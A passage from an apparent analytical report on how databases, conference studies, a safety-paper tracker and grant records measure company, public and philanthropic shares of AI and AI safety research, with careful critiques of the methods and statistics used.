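The ACL Anthology study found 378,906 affiliations for 332,008 author entries, or about 114 for every 100, so second affiliations are fairly common. Databases sometimes drop them. In the 2021 comparison, one author's second affiliation, the University of Babylon, was in Scopus and Web of Science but missing from Dimensions and Microsoft Academic. If a database dropped Google DeepMind from the fifth author of the invented paper, only two of the five authors would have a company affiliation. The paper would then be classified as a university paper under the majority rule, and its fractional company share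 would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

Job moves can make affiliation data misleading. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, found that OpenAlex credited OpenAI with AlexNet, an image-recognition system that three University of Toronto researchers built in 2012. One of the three, Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI in 2015. Even when the database is correct, a student who finishes a project at a university and joins Anthropic before the paper comes out may list either affiliation.

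**Visits and fellowships.** Aidan Gomez listed the University of Toronto as his affiliation on *Attention Is All You Need*, with a footnote saying he had done the work at Google Brain. A program that reads only the top of the first page would miss the footnote. Anthropic's fellows, who are not officially employees, raise the same difficulty. If the lead author of the invented paper had done the work as a fellow, she might have listed Anthropic instead of her university, and the paper would have counted as a company paper under the lead-author rule.

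Affiliation data can list a paper's funders as its authors' employers. *OpenAlex* (2025) shows a record in which the software had mixed an author's real affiliation with organisations from the funding section and a South Korean pharmaceutical company that had no apparent connection to the paper. The same error on an AI paper could turn an acknowledgement of API credits from Anthropic into an Anthropic affiliation.

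### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the databases

OpenAlex takes its list of institutions from ROR. Anyone can ask ROR to add a missing company, and according to ROR's *General questions*, an approved single request generally appears in four to six weeks. But an entry doesn't ensure that OpenAlex will link the company's papers to it.

In 2023, Cottier and colleagues, all at the research group Epoch, used OpenAlex to collect 66,175 AI papers by leading companies. OpenAlex returned so few papers from OpenAI that they found and added 82 by hand. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was too new to include in their publication counts.

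Lovakov and Sterligov's results can't show whether this coverage has improved, because AI companies publish mostly outside journals. The safest check is to take a list of papers from each company's own website and see how many OpenAlex returns under that company's name. Without this check, an analyst could easily mistake a gap in the database for a company that publishes little.

Studies also differ on whether to count Google DeepMind as part of Google. Cottier and colleagues counted it separately because it had long operated with a good deal of independence, while the ACL Anthology study merged the two. If, for example, Google's other laboratories have 30% of company papers, DeepMind has 20% and one other company has 50%, the HHI is 0.38 when DeepMind is counted separately and 0.50 when it is counted as part of Google.

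ROR records which organisations are part of others, and OpenAlex uses this to add a subsidiary's papers to its parent's total. Scopus has its own system, in which institutions can define their subdivisions. In February 2026, Scopus listed 202,000 papers under LMU Munich's main entry and 239,000 with its subdivisions included. Two databases can therefore give different totals for Google even if both record every affiliation correctly.

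### Company authors at five conferences

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to read the papers directly instead of relying on the databases. They covered 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 at five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS). They mainly studied whether researchers shared their code and data, but also recorded whether any author worked for a company. The US National Science Foundation, the Research Council of Norway and Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation supported the work.

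The share of papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably, but it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. Coakley and colleagues plot the yearly shares without printing the values, though their accuracy test allows a rough estimate of the overall share. They labelled 160 random papers by hand and found that the model classified company papers with 92.96% precision and 97.06% recall. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures fit only one set of counts, in which 68 of the 160 papers, or about 43%, had a company author. With a sample this small, the true share for the whole period could be anywhere from about 35% to 50%.

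Most conference papers with a company author are probably collaborations. Coakley and colleagues developed their method on 400 AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2013 to 2016, of which 69 had at least one company author and 11 had only company authors. The share of papers with any company author in those years therefore mostly measured how often companies and universities worked together.

Coakley and colleagues write that fewer industry papers now appear, but a falling share doesn't show that the number fell. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the company share would have to fall by about 45%, for example from 40% to 22%, before the number of company papers fell. Universities may simply have increased their output faster than companies did.

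They also suggest that companies have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products, and that the papers companies still submit are essentially academic research. This is plausible but untested, since the data don't include papers that companies chose not to publish.

The study's method of classifying papers and its choice of venues matter more for safety research than for AI as a whole. The model had to label each paper as academic, industrial or a mixture, which left no obvious place for nonprofits. It was also instructed to treat email addresses ending in ".ai" or ".com" as a sign of a company, so it could easily count FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, as a company. The study left out workshops and NeurIPS's track for datasets and benchmarks, where safety researchers publish some of their tests.

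### Company funding at ten conferences

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted companies by acknowledgement, using Scopus funding data for 49,811 papers at ten conferences: AAAI, IJCAI, CVPR, ICCV, ICLR, ICML, ACL, EMNLP, SIGIR and WSDM. They used ICML in place of NeurIPS, which they couldn't match in Scopus. Their data end in 2022. Lower Saxony's science ministry and the Volkswagen Foundation, a charity independent of the carmaker, supported the study.

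To find the companies, they collected 78,333 funder names from the conference papers and from papers up to two citations away. One person reviewed the 4,206 most common names, which made up 74% of all mentions, and identified 216 companies after merging different spellings. A program then searched the rarer names for close matches to those 216, so a small company with a distinct name and only a few mentions could not be included. Although the paper's title refers to "Big Tech", the list includes any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit.

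Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Scopus added funder data only in 2013, so the much lower figures for earlier years, such as 0.6% in 1998, may partly reflect missing records. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, and public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%. Gnewuch and colleagues found no funder for the rest.

The 2020 peak falls within the period when Coakley and colleagues found the most company authors, so a fault in one kind of record is less likely to explain either result. However, four of the five conferences in that study are also among these ten. Both studies also measure shares of a growing total, so rapid growth in university papers could have lowered both shares.

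Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies have been moving away from conferences towards preprints and their own websites, where Meta and OpenAI published their reports on LLaMA and GPT-4. They also mention cost-cutting after the pandemic. Their data include neither papers published elsewhere nor the companies' budgets, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Do company-funded papers have more influence?

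The study's best-known results concern citations.

| | Company-funded | Otherwise funded | No funder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| h-index | 570 | 893 | 380 |
| h-index divided by papers | 11.9% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

The medians are the most informative of these figures because a few heavily cited papers can't distort them. The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding. But Gnewuch and colleagues did not adjust for publication year, conference, topic or the authors' reputation. Companies may choose to fund researchers whose work would have been widely cited anyway.

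The abstract uses the last row to claim that 12% of company-funded papers achieved high citation rates, compared with 4% of otherwise funded papers and 2% of the rest. This is a misreading of the h-index, which is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. The percentages can't be compared because each group has a different citation threshold: the 12% are company-funded papers with at least 570 citations, and the 4% are otherwise funded papers with at least 893.

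Dividing an h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups. For example, ten papers with 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 citations have an h-index of 4, or 40% of the papers, because five have at least four citations but only four have at least five. Adding ten more papers with the same citation counts raises the h-index to 6, which is only 30% of the twenty papers, though the typical paper is cited just as often. Papers with other funding outnumber company-funded ones by more than five to one, so group size alone probably explains a large part of the gap between 12% and 4%.

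Gnewuch and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and write that funding type therefore accounts for 13.3% of the variance. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, 0.133² or about 1.8%, so funding type is a very weak guide to how often any particular paper will be cited. They attribute the correlation to Levene's test, which compares how spread out groups are and doesn't produce a correlation. Their very low p-value adds little, because with nearly 50,000 papers even a correlation of 0.02 would be highly significant.

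The claim that company-funded research is insular is based on a difference of 2 percentage points. For each group of papers, Gnewuch and colleagues calculated what share of its citations went to company-funded work, and compared it with the average for all three groups. The share for company-funded papers was 2 points above that average, and 3 points above the share for the other two groups, because the average includes the company-funded papers themselves.

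That is a modest preference, and the other two groups favoured their own kind by more. The abstract nevertheless describes company-funded work as more insular than work without funding, which is the opposite of the result on this measure. The larger groups may have scored higher partly because there were more of their own papers to cite, so the measure doesn't rank the three fairly.

The title also mentions a "larger recency bias". Company-funded papers cited work that was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding, a difference of about seven weeks.

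### What "non-funded" means

Gnewuch and colleagues call the third group "non-funded", but this only means that their method found no funder. The group may include papers that did name one, because they marked a funder as "non-funded" when they couldn't find enough information to tell whether it was a company. Papers in the group may also have had funding that their authors or the database left out.

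For example, the acknowledgements in the paper by Cottier and colleagues list eight people who gave comments, but no funder. A program would class the paper as non-funded, although two of its three authors worked only at Epoch and were presumably paid.

Papers by company staff are the largest concern because they seldom list the employer as a funder, so they are grouped with papers by students with no grant as having no identified funder. At ICLR and ICML, the two machine-learning conferences in the study, 53% of papers had no identified funder, compared with about 40% overall. Company staff may account for some of the difference, though the study didn't test this.

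This also makes the median of 10 citations hard to interpret. If the group includes heavily cited company papers, the median for papers that truly had no funding is even lower. Alternatively, Scopus may be missing both the funders and the citations of some papers.

### Why the two counts differ

About 43% of papers had a company author in Coakley and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, while about 10% acknowledged a company in Gnewuch and colleagues' data. The conferences and years differ somewhat, and Scopus misses some funders. But the gap would remain even with perfect records, because searching by affiliation and searching by acknowledgement find different papers.

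| Paper | Company by affiliation? | Company by acknowledgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, no acknowledgement | Yes | No |
| University team with an Apple fellowship and OpenAI credits | No | Yes |
| University and Google authors who thank Google for a grant | Yes | Yes |
| University team with a grant from the Alignment Project | No | No |

The second row is the paper by Buyl and colleagues. In the last row, company money reached the researchers through a pooled fund, and neither method finds it.

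Gnewuch and colleagues prefer acknowledgements, arguing that funding shapes research directly and so indicates industry influence more precisely than affiliations do. This argument works well for papers by university researchers, whose affiliations don't show company grants, but badly for papers by company employees, whose employer can direct the whole project without being named in the acknowledgements.

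Aitken and colleagues counted affiliations, so they could not see which university authors had company money. They therefore describe their result as a lower bound on industry presence, and they recommend that conferences require authors to list every source of funding. The result is a lower bound only on involvement of some kind. The any-author rule can overstate how much research companies fund, because a company with one author among ten didn't necessarily pay for most of the work.

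Affiliations are therefore the better record of how much research company employees do, and acknowledgements are the better record of how widely company money supports researchers elsewhere. Affiliations are preferably counted fractionally, so that a paper with one company co-author among several isn't credited entirely to the company. To estimate how many papers had any company support, an analyst needs both records for the same set of papers and should count each paper once, because adding the 43% and the 10% would count papers like the one in the third row twice.

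## Who is named on AI safety papers

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset released in July 2026, records affiliations and acknowledgements for the same set of safety papers. Its developers present the results in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026). BlueDot Impact supported the project through its Rapid Grants programme. BlueDot receives money from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder thanked most often in the papers.

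### How the tracker finds papers and funders

The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was put into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class, which covers the most advanced AI systems and misalignment, contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2%.

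Most of these papers are recent. The model found 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers), 101 in 2023 (1.5%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. The developers publish the model's reasoning for every safety paper, but do not report its precision or recall in their post.

In a second pass through the full texts, a program searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a fixed list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then classified each hit as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. This raises precision by separating support from mere mentions, such as when a paper names Anthropic because it tests the company's models. It can't raise recall, because the model only checks names the program found.

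The developers could retrieve the text of about 2,300 safety papers, and about 600 of them had a verified link to something on the list. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was credited on 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund on 10, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and makes grants, on 8.

The other 1,700 papers may have had funders that are not on the list.

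### The falling share of linked papers

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text (16%) had one. The developers call this share "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild. Nine papers are too few for a useful percentage, but the fall doesn't depend on them. If about 600 papers have a link and 150 of those are from 2026, then about 450 of the 1,329 safety papers from 2019 to 2025 had one, or about 34%, which is more than twice the 2026 share.

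The developers conclude that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the established safety organisations. This is probably right, but using a fixed list would also produce some of the decline. New safety groups and funders appear every year, and until someone adds them to the list, their papers count as unlinked.

Open Philanthropy changed its name in late 2025, which could have a similar effect because authors preparing papers for the 2026 conferences could have used either name. A keyword list with only the old name would miss papers that used only the new one, in the year with the most safety papers. The developers have published their code and data, so anyone who wants to use the 2026 figures should first check whether the list includes both names.

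### Which organisation comes first

The tracker ranks research organisations by how many papers they led and by how many have at least one affiliated author. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. Companies rank highest by affiliation, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

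The lead-organisation ranking counts a company as the lead only if its own authors led the paper, so one DeepMind co-author among several from universities isn't enough. The developers say the model's standard for other organisations was deliberately looser, and that some papers were credited to Mila because one of its members had been a co-author or mentor. A fellowship programme counts as the host even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements.

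If a MATS fellow writes a paper with a mentor from Anthropic, the first ranking credits MATS and the second credits Anthropic. DeepMind led about 40% of the safety papers on which it appears, and the tracker attributes the rest to others. The first ranking is better for identifying which organisations produce papers, though it counts Mila's papers leniently, which makes second place doubtful. The second is better for measuring how widely company researchers take part, but neither ranking measures who funded the work.

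The three companies together appear on at most 232 safety papers, about 10% of those with retrievable text. The number is lower if some papers have authors from two of them. In Coakley and colleagues' hand-labelled sample of AI conference papers, roughly 43% have a company author, but that figure includes every company rather than only three, so the difference doesn't show that companies are less involved in safety than in AI generally.

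### Two denominators for Open Philanthropy

How concentrated the funding looks depends on what one divides Open Philanthropy's 120 papers by.

| Denominator | Calculation | Share | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits to the three named philanthropic funders | 120 / (120 + 10 + 8) | 87% | How far is Open Philanthropy ahead of the other two? |
| All safety papers in the tracker | 120 / 2,328 | 5% | How many safety papers at these conferences name Open Philanthropy? |

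Both figures are correct. When safety researchers at these conferences thank one of the three funders, they nearly always thank Open Philanthropy, but the great majority of safety papers thank none of them. The first figure is relevant to whether other philanthropic funders could replace Open Philanthropy if it stopped making grants. The second is relevant to the claim that Open Philanthropy "funds the field", and it gives that claim little support, at least for conference papers.

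Open Philanthropy is credited on about 20% of the 600 papers with a link to any listed organisation or funder, a share that falls between those for the other two denominators. These papers come closest to what people usually mean by the AI safety community, so someone inside that community would understandably think Open Philanthropy more important than the 5% figure suggests.

The HHI for the three funders, based on their shares of credits, is 0.76, which is very high, but it would fall with every funder added. If another ten funders had five credits each, Open Philanthropy's share would drop from 87% to 64% and the HHI to about 0.42. The 87% is therefore best read as Open Philanthropy's share among these three funders, not its share of all philanthropic support.

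The 5%, by contrast, is too low, because the search misses some acknowledgements and can't trace money through intermediaries. But even if the search found only half of the papers that thank Open Philanthropy, the true share would be about 10%. Both percentages count large and small grants equally, so they don't measure shares of money.

### What the search can't find

A search for listed names can't find a funder that isn't on the list. The developers say their list covers safety organisations, programmes and funders, and all the funder counts in their post are for philanthropies. A national research council that funds all of science doesn't obviously belong on such a list. If the list leaves it out, a paper that acknowledges both the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy is counted for Open Philanthropy but not for the government. The published counts therefore can't be used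 to compare philanthropic with public funding.

OpenAI and Anthropic are on the list as research organisations, so the program should find their names in acknowledgements, but the post gives no separate total for papers that thank a company for money or API credits. A search limited to safety organisations would also miss companies like Apple, which funded a fellowship for Buyl and colleagues' paper.

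The search also covers only the first-page affiliations and the beginning of the acknowledgements, so it can miss a mentor or funder thanked deep in an appendix. In a revised version of their post, the developers estimate that the search missed around 10% of organisational affiliations.

On that estimate, Google DeepMind's count would rise from 107 papers to about 119, which hardly changes the overall result. But the estimate is for affiliations and may not apply to funders, who are usually named in the acknowledgements, where the search is weaker. It also can't cover organisations missing from the list. The developers rightly call their results a lower bound.

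A more serious gap is that the tracker leaves out work published outside the three conferences, such as preprints, workshop papers and blog posts. It has only 9 papers on control (keeping an AI system from causing harm even if it is misaligned) and 5 on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them). Both are active areas of safety research, so much of the work on them has presumably come out in forms the tracker doesn't cover.

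Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which Coefficient Giving funded, includes blog posts as well as papers. It lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI. These are selected examples from a single year, so they are weak evidence about totals. Still, Anthropic ranks first here but last of the three in the tracker, which would make sense if it published more of its safety work outside conferences than the other two.

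Researchers have also built collections by asking safety organisations for their work, which creates another bias. One compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI stands for transformative AI) said their best methods were asking safety organisations what they had produced and taking references from review articles. These methods find reports that no conference would list, but they favour organisations the compilers already know. A count of papers by organisation would therefore partly reflect which organisations the compilers had asked.

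For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) started with a collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added papers from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. (Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind as affiliations.) The collection suits their purpose of comparing the topics of AI safety and AI ethics. It would be a poor basis for measuring how much safety research the big labs produce, because they added some papers specifically from those labs.

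### The Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition

The tracker's safety class is fairly narrow. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a much broader one. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field as research on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side ..." in real use. This definition covers alignment as well as explainability, bias, fairness, testing, and robustness to noisy or hostile data. It excludes most work on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and studies of AI safety research itself.

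ETO would count much of the work in the tracker's other classes as AI safety, including methods for making credit-scoring models less biased, which fall under ethics and fairness in the tracker.

CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules, many based on keywords, to predict whether an article was about safety, and kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%. It used these rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on the result. ETO tells readers to treat the numbers as estimates, partly because informed people can disagree about what counts as safety research. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for part of the work on topic classification, according to ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the website that publishes the counts.

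The almanac's page on *AI safety* credits US organisations with 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The tracker has 585 safety papers for the same six years. Most of the difference is probably because the almanac covers journals and conferences of all kinds, while the tracker covers only three conferences.

The leading names are also different. Carnegie Mellon University is first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The leading company, presumably Google, has 363, followed by Microsoft with 326, IBM with 241, Amazon with 194 and Tencent with 162. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the top ten companies, which include the car parts and appliance maker Robert Bosch with 93 articles and end with Baidu at 76.

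If the leading company is Google, it appears on about 0.6% of ETO's safety articles, while Google DeepMind alone appears on almost 5% of the tracker's. ETO also has a separate list of the most-cited tenth of articles from each year. The same company appears on 119 of these, or about 2%, so its share more than triples among the most-cited articles, even though the definition of safety stays the same.

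ETO uses the any-author rule, and some articles have no affiliation data. These gaps can affect the counts more than real changes in the field do. ETO's earlier edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of AI research. American organisations had authors on 30% of them, and Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most articles.

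The US total is more than 1,500 articles lower in the newer edition, even though the world total is about 11,000 higher. The newer edition replaced 2018 with 2024, but that can't explain the fall, because US output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so 2024 almost certainly has more American articles than 2018. The underlying data must have changed. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate affiliation records, which may be the reason. Comparing the two editions directly would therefore show a decline in American output that didn't happen.

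### CSET's clusters

An earlier CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), instead looked for groups of papers that cite one another. It limited safety to three technical areas: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want from their behaviour or feedback.

They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword such as "adversarial example" or "imitation learning". After reading titles they kept 13, and after reading samples of abstracts they kept the 8 in which at least 40% of papers seemed relevant. These 8 clusters held 15,197 papers, less than 1% of AI research at the time. Judging by the relevance estimates for each cluster, about 12,500 of them were about safety. Those estimates are uncertain, since one reward-learning cluster is listed as 81% relevant in the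 main text and 56% in an appendix.

Toner and Acharya's total oddly left out a separate cluster of 1,268 papers that contained *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped establish the field, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They described this cluster in an appendix but didn't count it because it wasn't mainly technical work on one of their three areas. The total did include thousands of papers on robots that learn by copying people, though Toner and Acharya themselves thought that much of this work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

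The three areas in the 2022 study came from a 2018 article by DeepMind's safety researchers and a list of topics for Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship. These were reasonable sources for a definition in 2022, and the study compared countries, not funders. But if someone used the same categories to measure how much safety research DeepMind or Open Philanthropy supports, the two organisations would have helped define the field in which their shares were being measured.

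ETO's current map of research clusters uses a looser threshold. According to the map's *Documentation*, a cluster counts as AI safety if at least 10% of its recent articles do. The map also gives the percentage of each cluster's articles that have an industry author. That percentage covers the whole cluster, so when only a tenth of the articles are about safety, it is very weak evidence of who does the safety work.

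### How the definition changes the funder mix

| Source | What counts as AI safety | Papers | Where the papers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Research Tracker | Advanced AI and misalignment | 2,328 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | An earlier safety collection, extended | 1,780 | Peer-reviewed papers, plus work from 35 labs and researchers |
| Toner and Acharya | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | 15,197 | Eight citation clusters |
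| ETO | AI that works as intended with few side effects | About 56,000 | English-language research, 2019–2024 |

None of the three sources below the tracker records funders, so they don't directly show each funder's share of papers under the broad definition, but we can still put a rough limit on Open Philanthropy's. If it had been thanked on 1,200 papers, ten times as many as the tracker found, that would be half of the tracker's safety papers but only about 2% of ETO's. On ETO's definition, Open Philanthropy is therefore a minor funder of AI safety research by number of papers, almost regardless of how many acknowledgements the tracker missed.

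A broader definition of AI safety can raise other funders' share of papers even if no funder changes what it pays for. In an invented example, 10 of 100 papers on misalignment acknowledge Coefficient Giving and 20 acknowledge a national research council. Broadening the definition adds 300 papers on fairness, explainability and robustness, of which 3 acknowledge Coefficient Giving and 150 acknowledge a research council. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 10% to about 3%, and the research councils' share rises from 20% to about 43%.

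The size of this shift in the real field is unknown, but its direction is plausible. Universities hold most of the top places in ETO's ranking, and Gnewuch and colleagues found that public or nonprofit bodies funded about half of the AI conference papers they studied.

A definition based on researchers' motives shifts the mix of funders the other way. In the discussion of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of its compilers called some papers by Dan Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher, borderline. The compiler thought the work was good but would have happened even if nobody were trying to make transformative AI safe. This test excludes research that ordinary science funders would have supported anyway. The remaining research comes disproportionately from people and foundations who care about extreme risks, so their share of the funding rises almost by definition.

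The tracker may have a milder form of the same bias because its model read only titles and abstracts. Two teams could do nearly identical work on adversarial robustness, one with a grant from a safety funder and the other with one from a research council. If the first team mentions misalignment in its abstract and the second doesn't, the model may classify only the first paper as safety. Safety funders would then appear on a larger share of safety papers than if the model had judged the work by its methods.

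An analyst could measure the effect of the definition separately from the effect of the venues by taking the papers from the tracker's three conferences, labeling each one under both definitions, and reading the acknowledgements of a random sample from each group. ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay describes AI safety labels for individual OpenAlex records, and OpenAlex now has funder data for many papers. Reading the acknowledgements directly would avoid the tracker's fixed list and OpenAlex's missing funders, and a few hundred papers would be enough for a rough comparison of public, company and philanthropic support.

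## What funders' grant records show about concentration

Grant records usually include the amount of each grant, and they make Coefficient Giving look far more important than the papers do. Authors credited it on about 5% of the safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker, but it gave about 72% of the philanthropic money that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists for 2025. The 72% figure is rough, because funders differ in what they record and what they leave out.

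### What each record contains

| Record | What a row usually contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grants database | Title, recipient, focus area, amount, date | Unpublished grants, names of researchers |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund lists | Donor, organisation, legal recipient, amount, purpose | Detail on projects, since the purpose is often "general support" |
| Long-Term Future Fund database | Recipient, short description, amount, date | Private grants, recent grants |
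| US and UK public award databases | Grant number, title, lead researcher, institution, dates, amount, abstract | A category for AI safety |
| Alignment Project awards | Project, researchers, institution | Which backer's money paid for which project |
| US nonprofit tax filings | Recipient, address, purpose, amount, tax year | Recent grants, and often the original donor |

Coefficient Giving's grant listings give little detail. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it listed $1,650,000 for the University of Texas at Austin, titled "Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory". The listing doesn't name the researcher, so anyone looking for the resulting papers has to work out who it is. The same grant appeared without an amount on Open Philanthropy's separate page of AI grants, so a program adding up that page would have counted it as zero. Some grants never appear.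 In its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Coefficient Giving commits to publishing only "many" grants, with exceptions where publication could put people at risk.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its grant lists name both the organisation that does the work and the charity that legally receives the money. One grant of $280,000 was for the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, but the legal recipient was the University of Cambridge. A coder who recorded only the legal recipient would credit the university and miss the research group.

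In November 2025, Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $36,566,000 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is more than the Long-Term Future Fund's total since 2017. EA Funds, which runs the fund, reports more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. The fund is closing, and EA Funds plans to leave private grants out of its successor's database but include them in the totals of its regular reports, so analysts will at least know how much money the database omits.

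The US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, which runs the UK's research councils, publish the fullest grant records. Analysts still have to search titles and abstracts for safety work, and it is hard to separate safety funding from the rest of a broad programme. In 2022, for example, UK Research and Innovation announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, covering areas from health and agriculture to responsible and trustworthy AI. Some of those students will work on safety, but most of the money is clearly for other work.

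UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first awards from the Alignment Project, chosen from more than 800 applications. It describes three of the projects but not how much each received. The fund's £27 million divided by 60 is £450,000 per project, but the average award could be much smaller, because the £27 million is what the backers have made available and the institute plans another round.

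US tax filings cover funders that don't publish their own lists of grants. The *Help Center* of Cause IQ, a company that sells data on nonprofits, describes a download of up to 2,500 grants per funder, with each recipient's name, tax number and address. The filings often come out a year or more after the grant. If a donor gives through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends gifts, the filing names the charity that holds the account.

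Databases that combine several sources have further gaps. Candid's *Share your grants data* explains that funders can appear as "Anonymous Funder". They can also submit one total for a subject and region, which Candid enters as a single grant to an anonymous recipient, preserving the sum but making many recipients look like one.

### Where totals go wrong

Counting regranted money twice makes a field look better funded and less concentrated than it is. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme for outside researchers that runs on a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. If a compiler lists the $12 million under both Open Philanthropy and FAR.AI, the total is $24 million and Open Philanthropy's share is 50%, although it supplied all the money. Compilers can avoid this by counting money only where it enters the field.

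Pooled funds make it harder to count each grant only once. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund each have a row in the bulletin, and both also back the Alignment Project. OpenAI announced its contribution to the project as $7.5 million, while the UK institute reports it as £5.6 million. A program that adds up announcements could easily count the two figures as separate gifts.

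Multi-year grants cause a different problem, because a total for one year could include either the whole commitment or that year's payment. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a three-year, $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which is about a third of that amount. Both figures come from parties to the grant, but the larger is probably the whole commitment and the smaller the first year's payment.

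The same confusion can affect a funder's whole budget. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the organisations a research field needs). It had also committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. The Next Web reports that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, put its giving for the year at $2 billion, about half of it for global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. That leaves only about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else. Either the plans grew between the two statements, or one figure is for commitments and the other for payments.

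A funder's commitment can also fail. Stephen McAleese, who estimated AI safety funding from several grant databases, counted about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund between February and August 2022. He left out later grants because the fund's backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt that November and many recipients had to return the money.

Then there is the question of what the money was for. These rows come from Open Philanthropy's lists:

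| Grant | Amount | Focus area | Research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, computing for AI safety research | $2,587,634 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Yes |
| University of Texas at Austin, AI safety and complexity theory | $1,650,000 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Yes |
| SeedAI, general support | $1,610,178 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Mostly policy |
| Speculative Technologies, leadership training | $500,000 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | No |
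| SecureBio, AI benchmark improvements | $37,000 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Yes |
| Epistea, AI safety conference | $200,000 | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | No |

The five grants in the AI focus area total $6.4 million, of which $4.3 million, or about two-thirds, went to research. Five grants are too few to reliably estimate research's share across the whole database, but they show why the focus area is a poor substitute for reading the titles. The focus area also leaves out some AI safety spending, such as the conference in the last row.

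Training grants often fall outside it too. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the record of a 2025 grant for a programme that teaches engineering skills to people who want to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under capacity building and converted the amount from £845,790 to about $1,037,061. It updated the amount in May 2025, so any copy of the database made before then would have an outdated figure.

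Other funders spend more on policy and the media. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a website for charities seeking grants, lists grants of $2,950,000 to the Improve the News Foundation, $1,500,000 to an association for safe and ethical AI, and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study AI's effect on global risk. Only the last is clearly for research, specifically policy research. A total for "AI safety" could reasonably include all three if the compiler says that the term includes advocacy.

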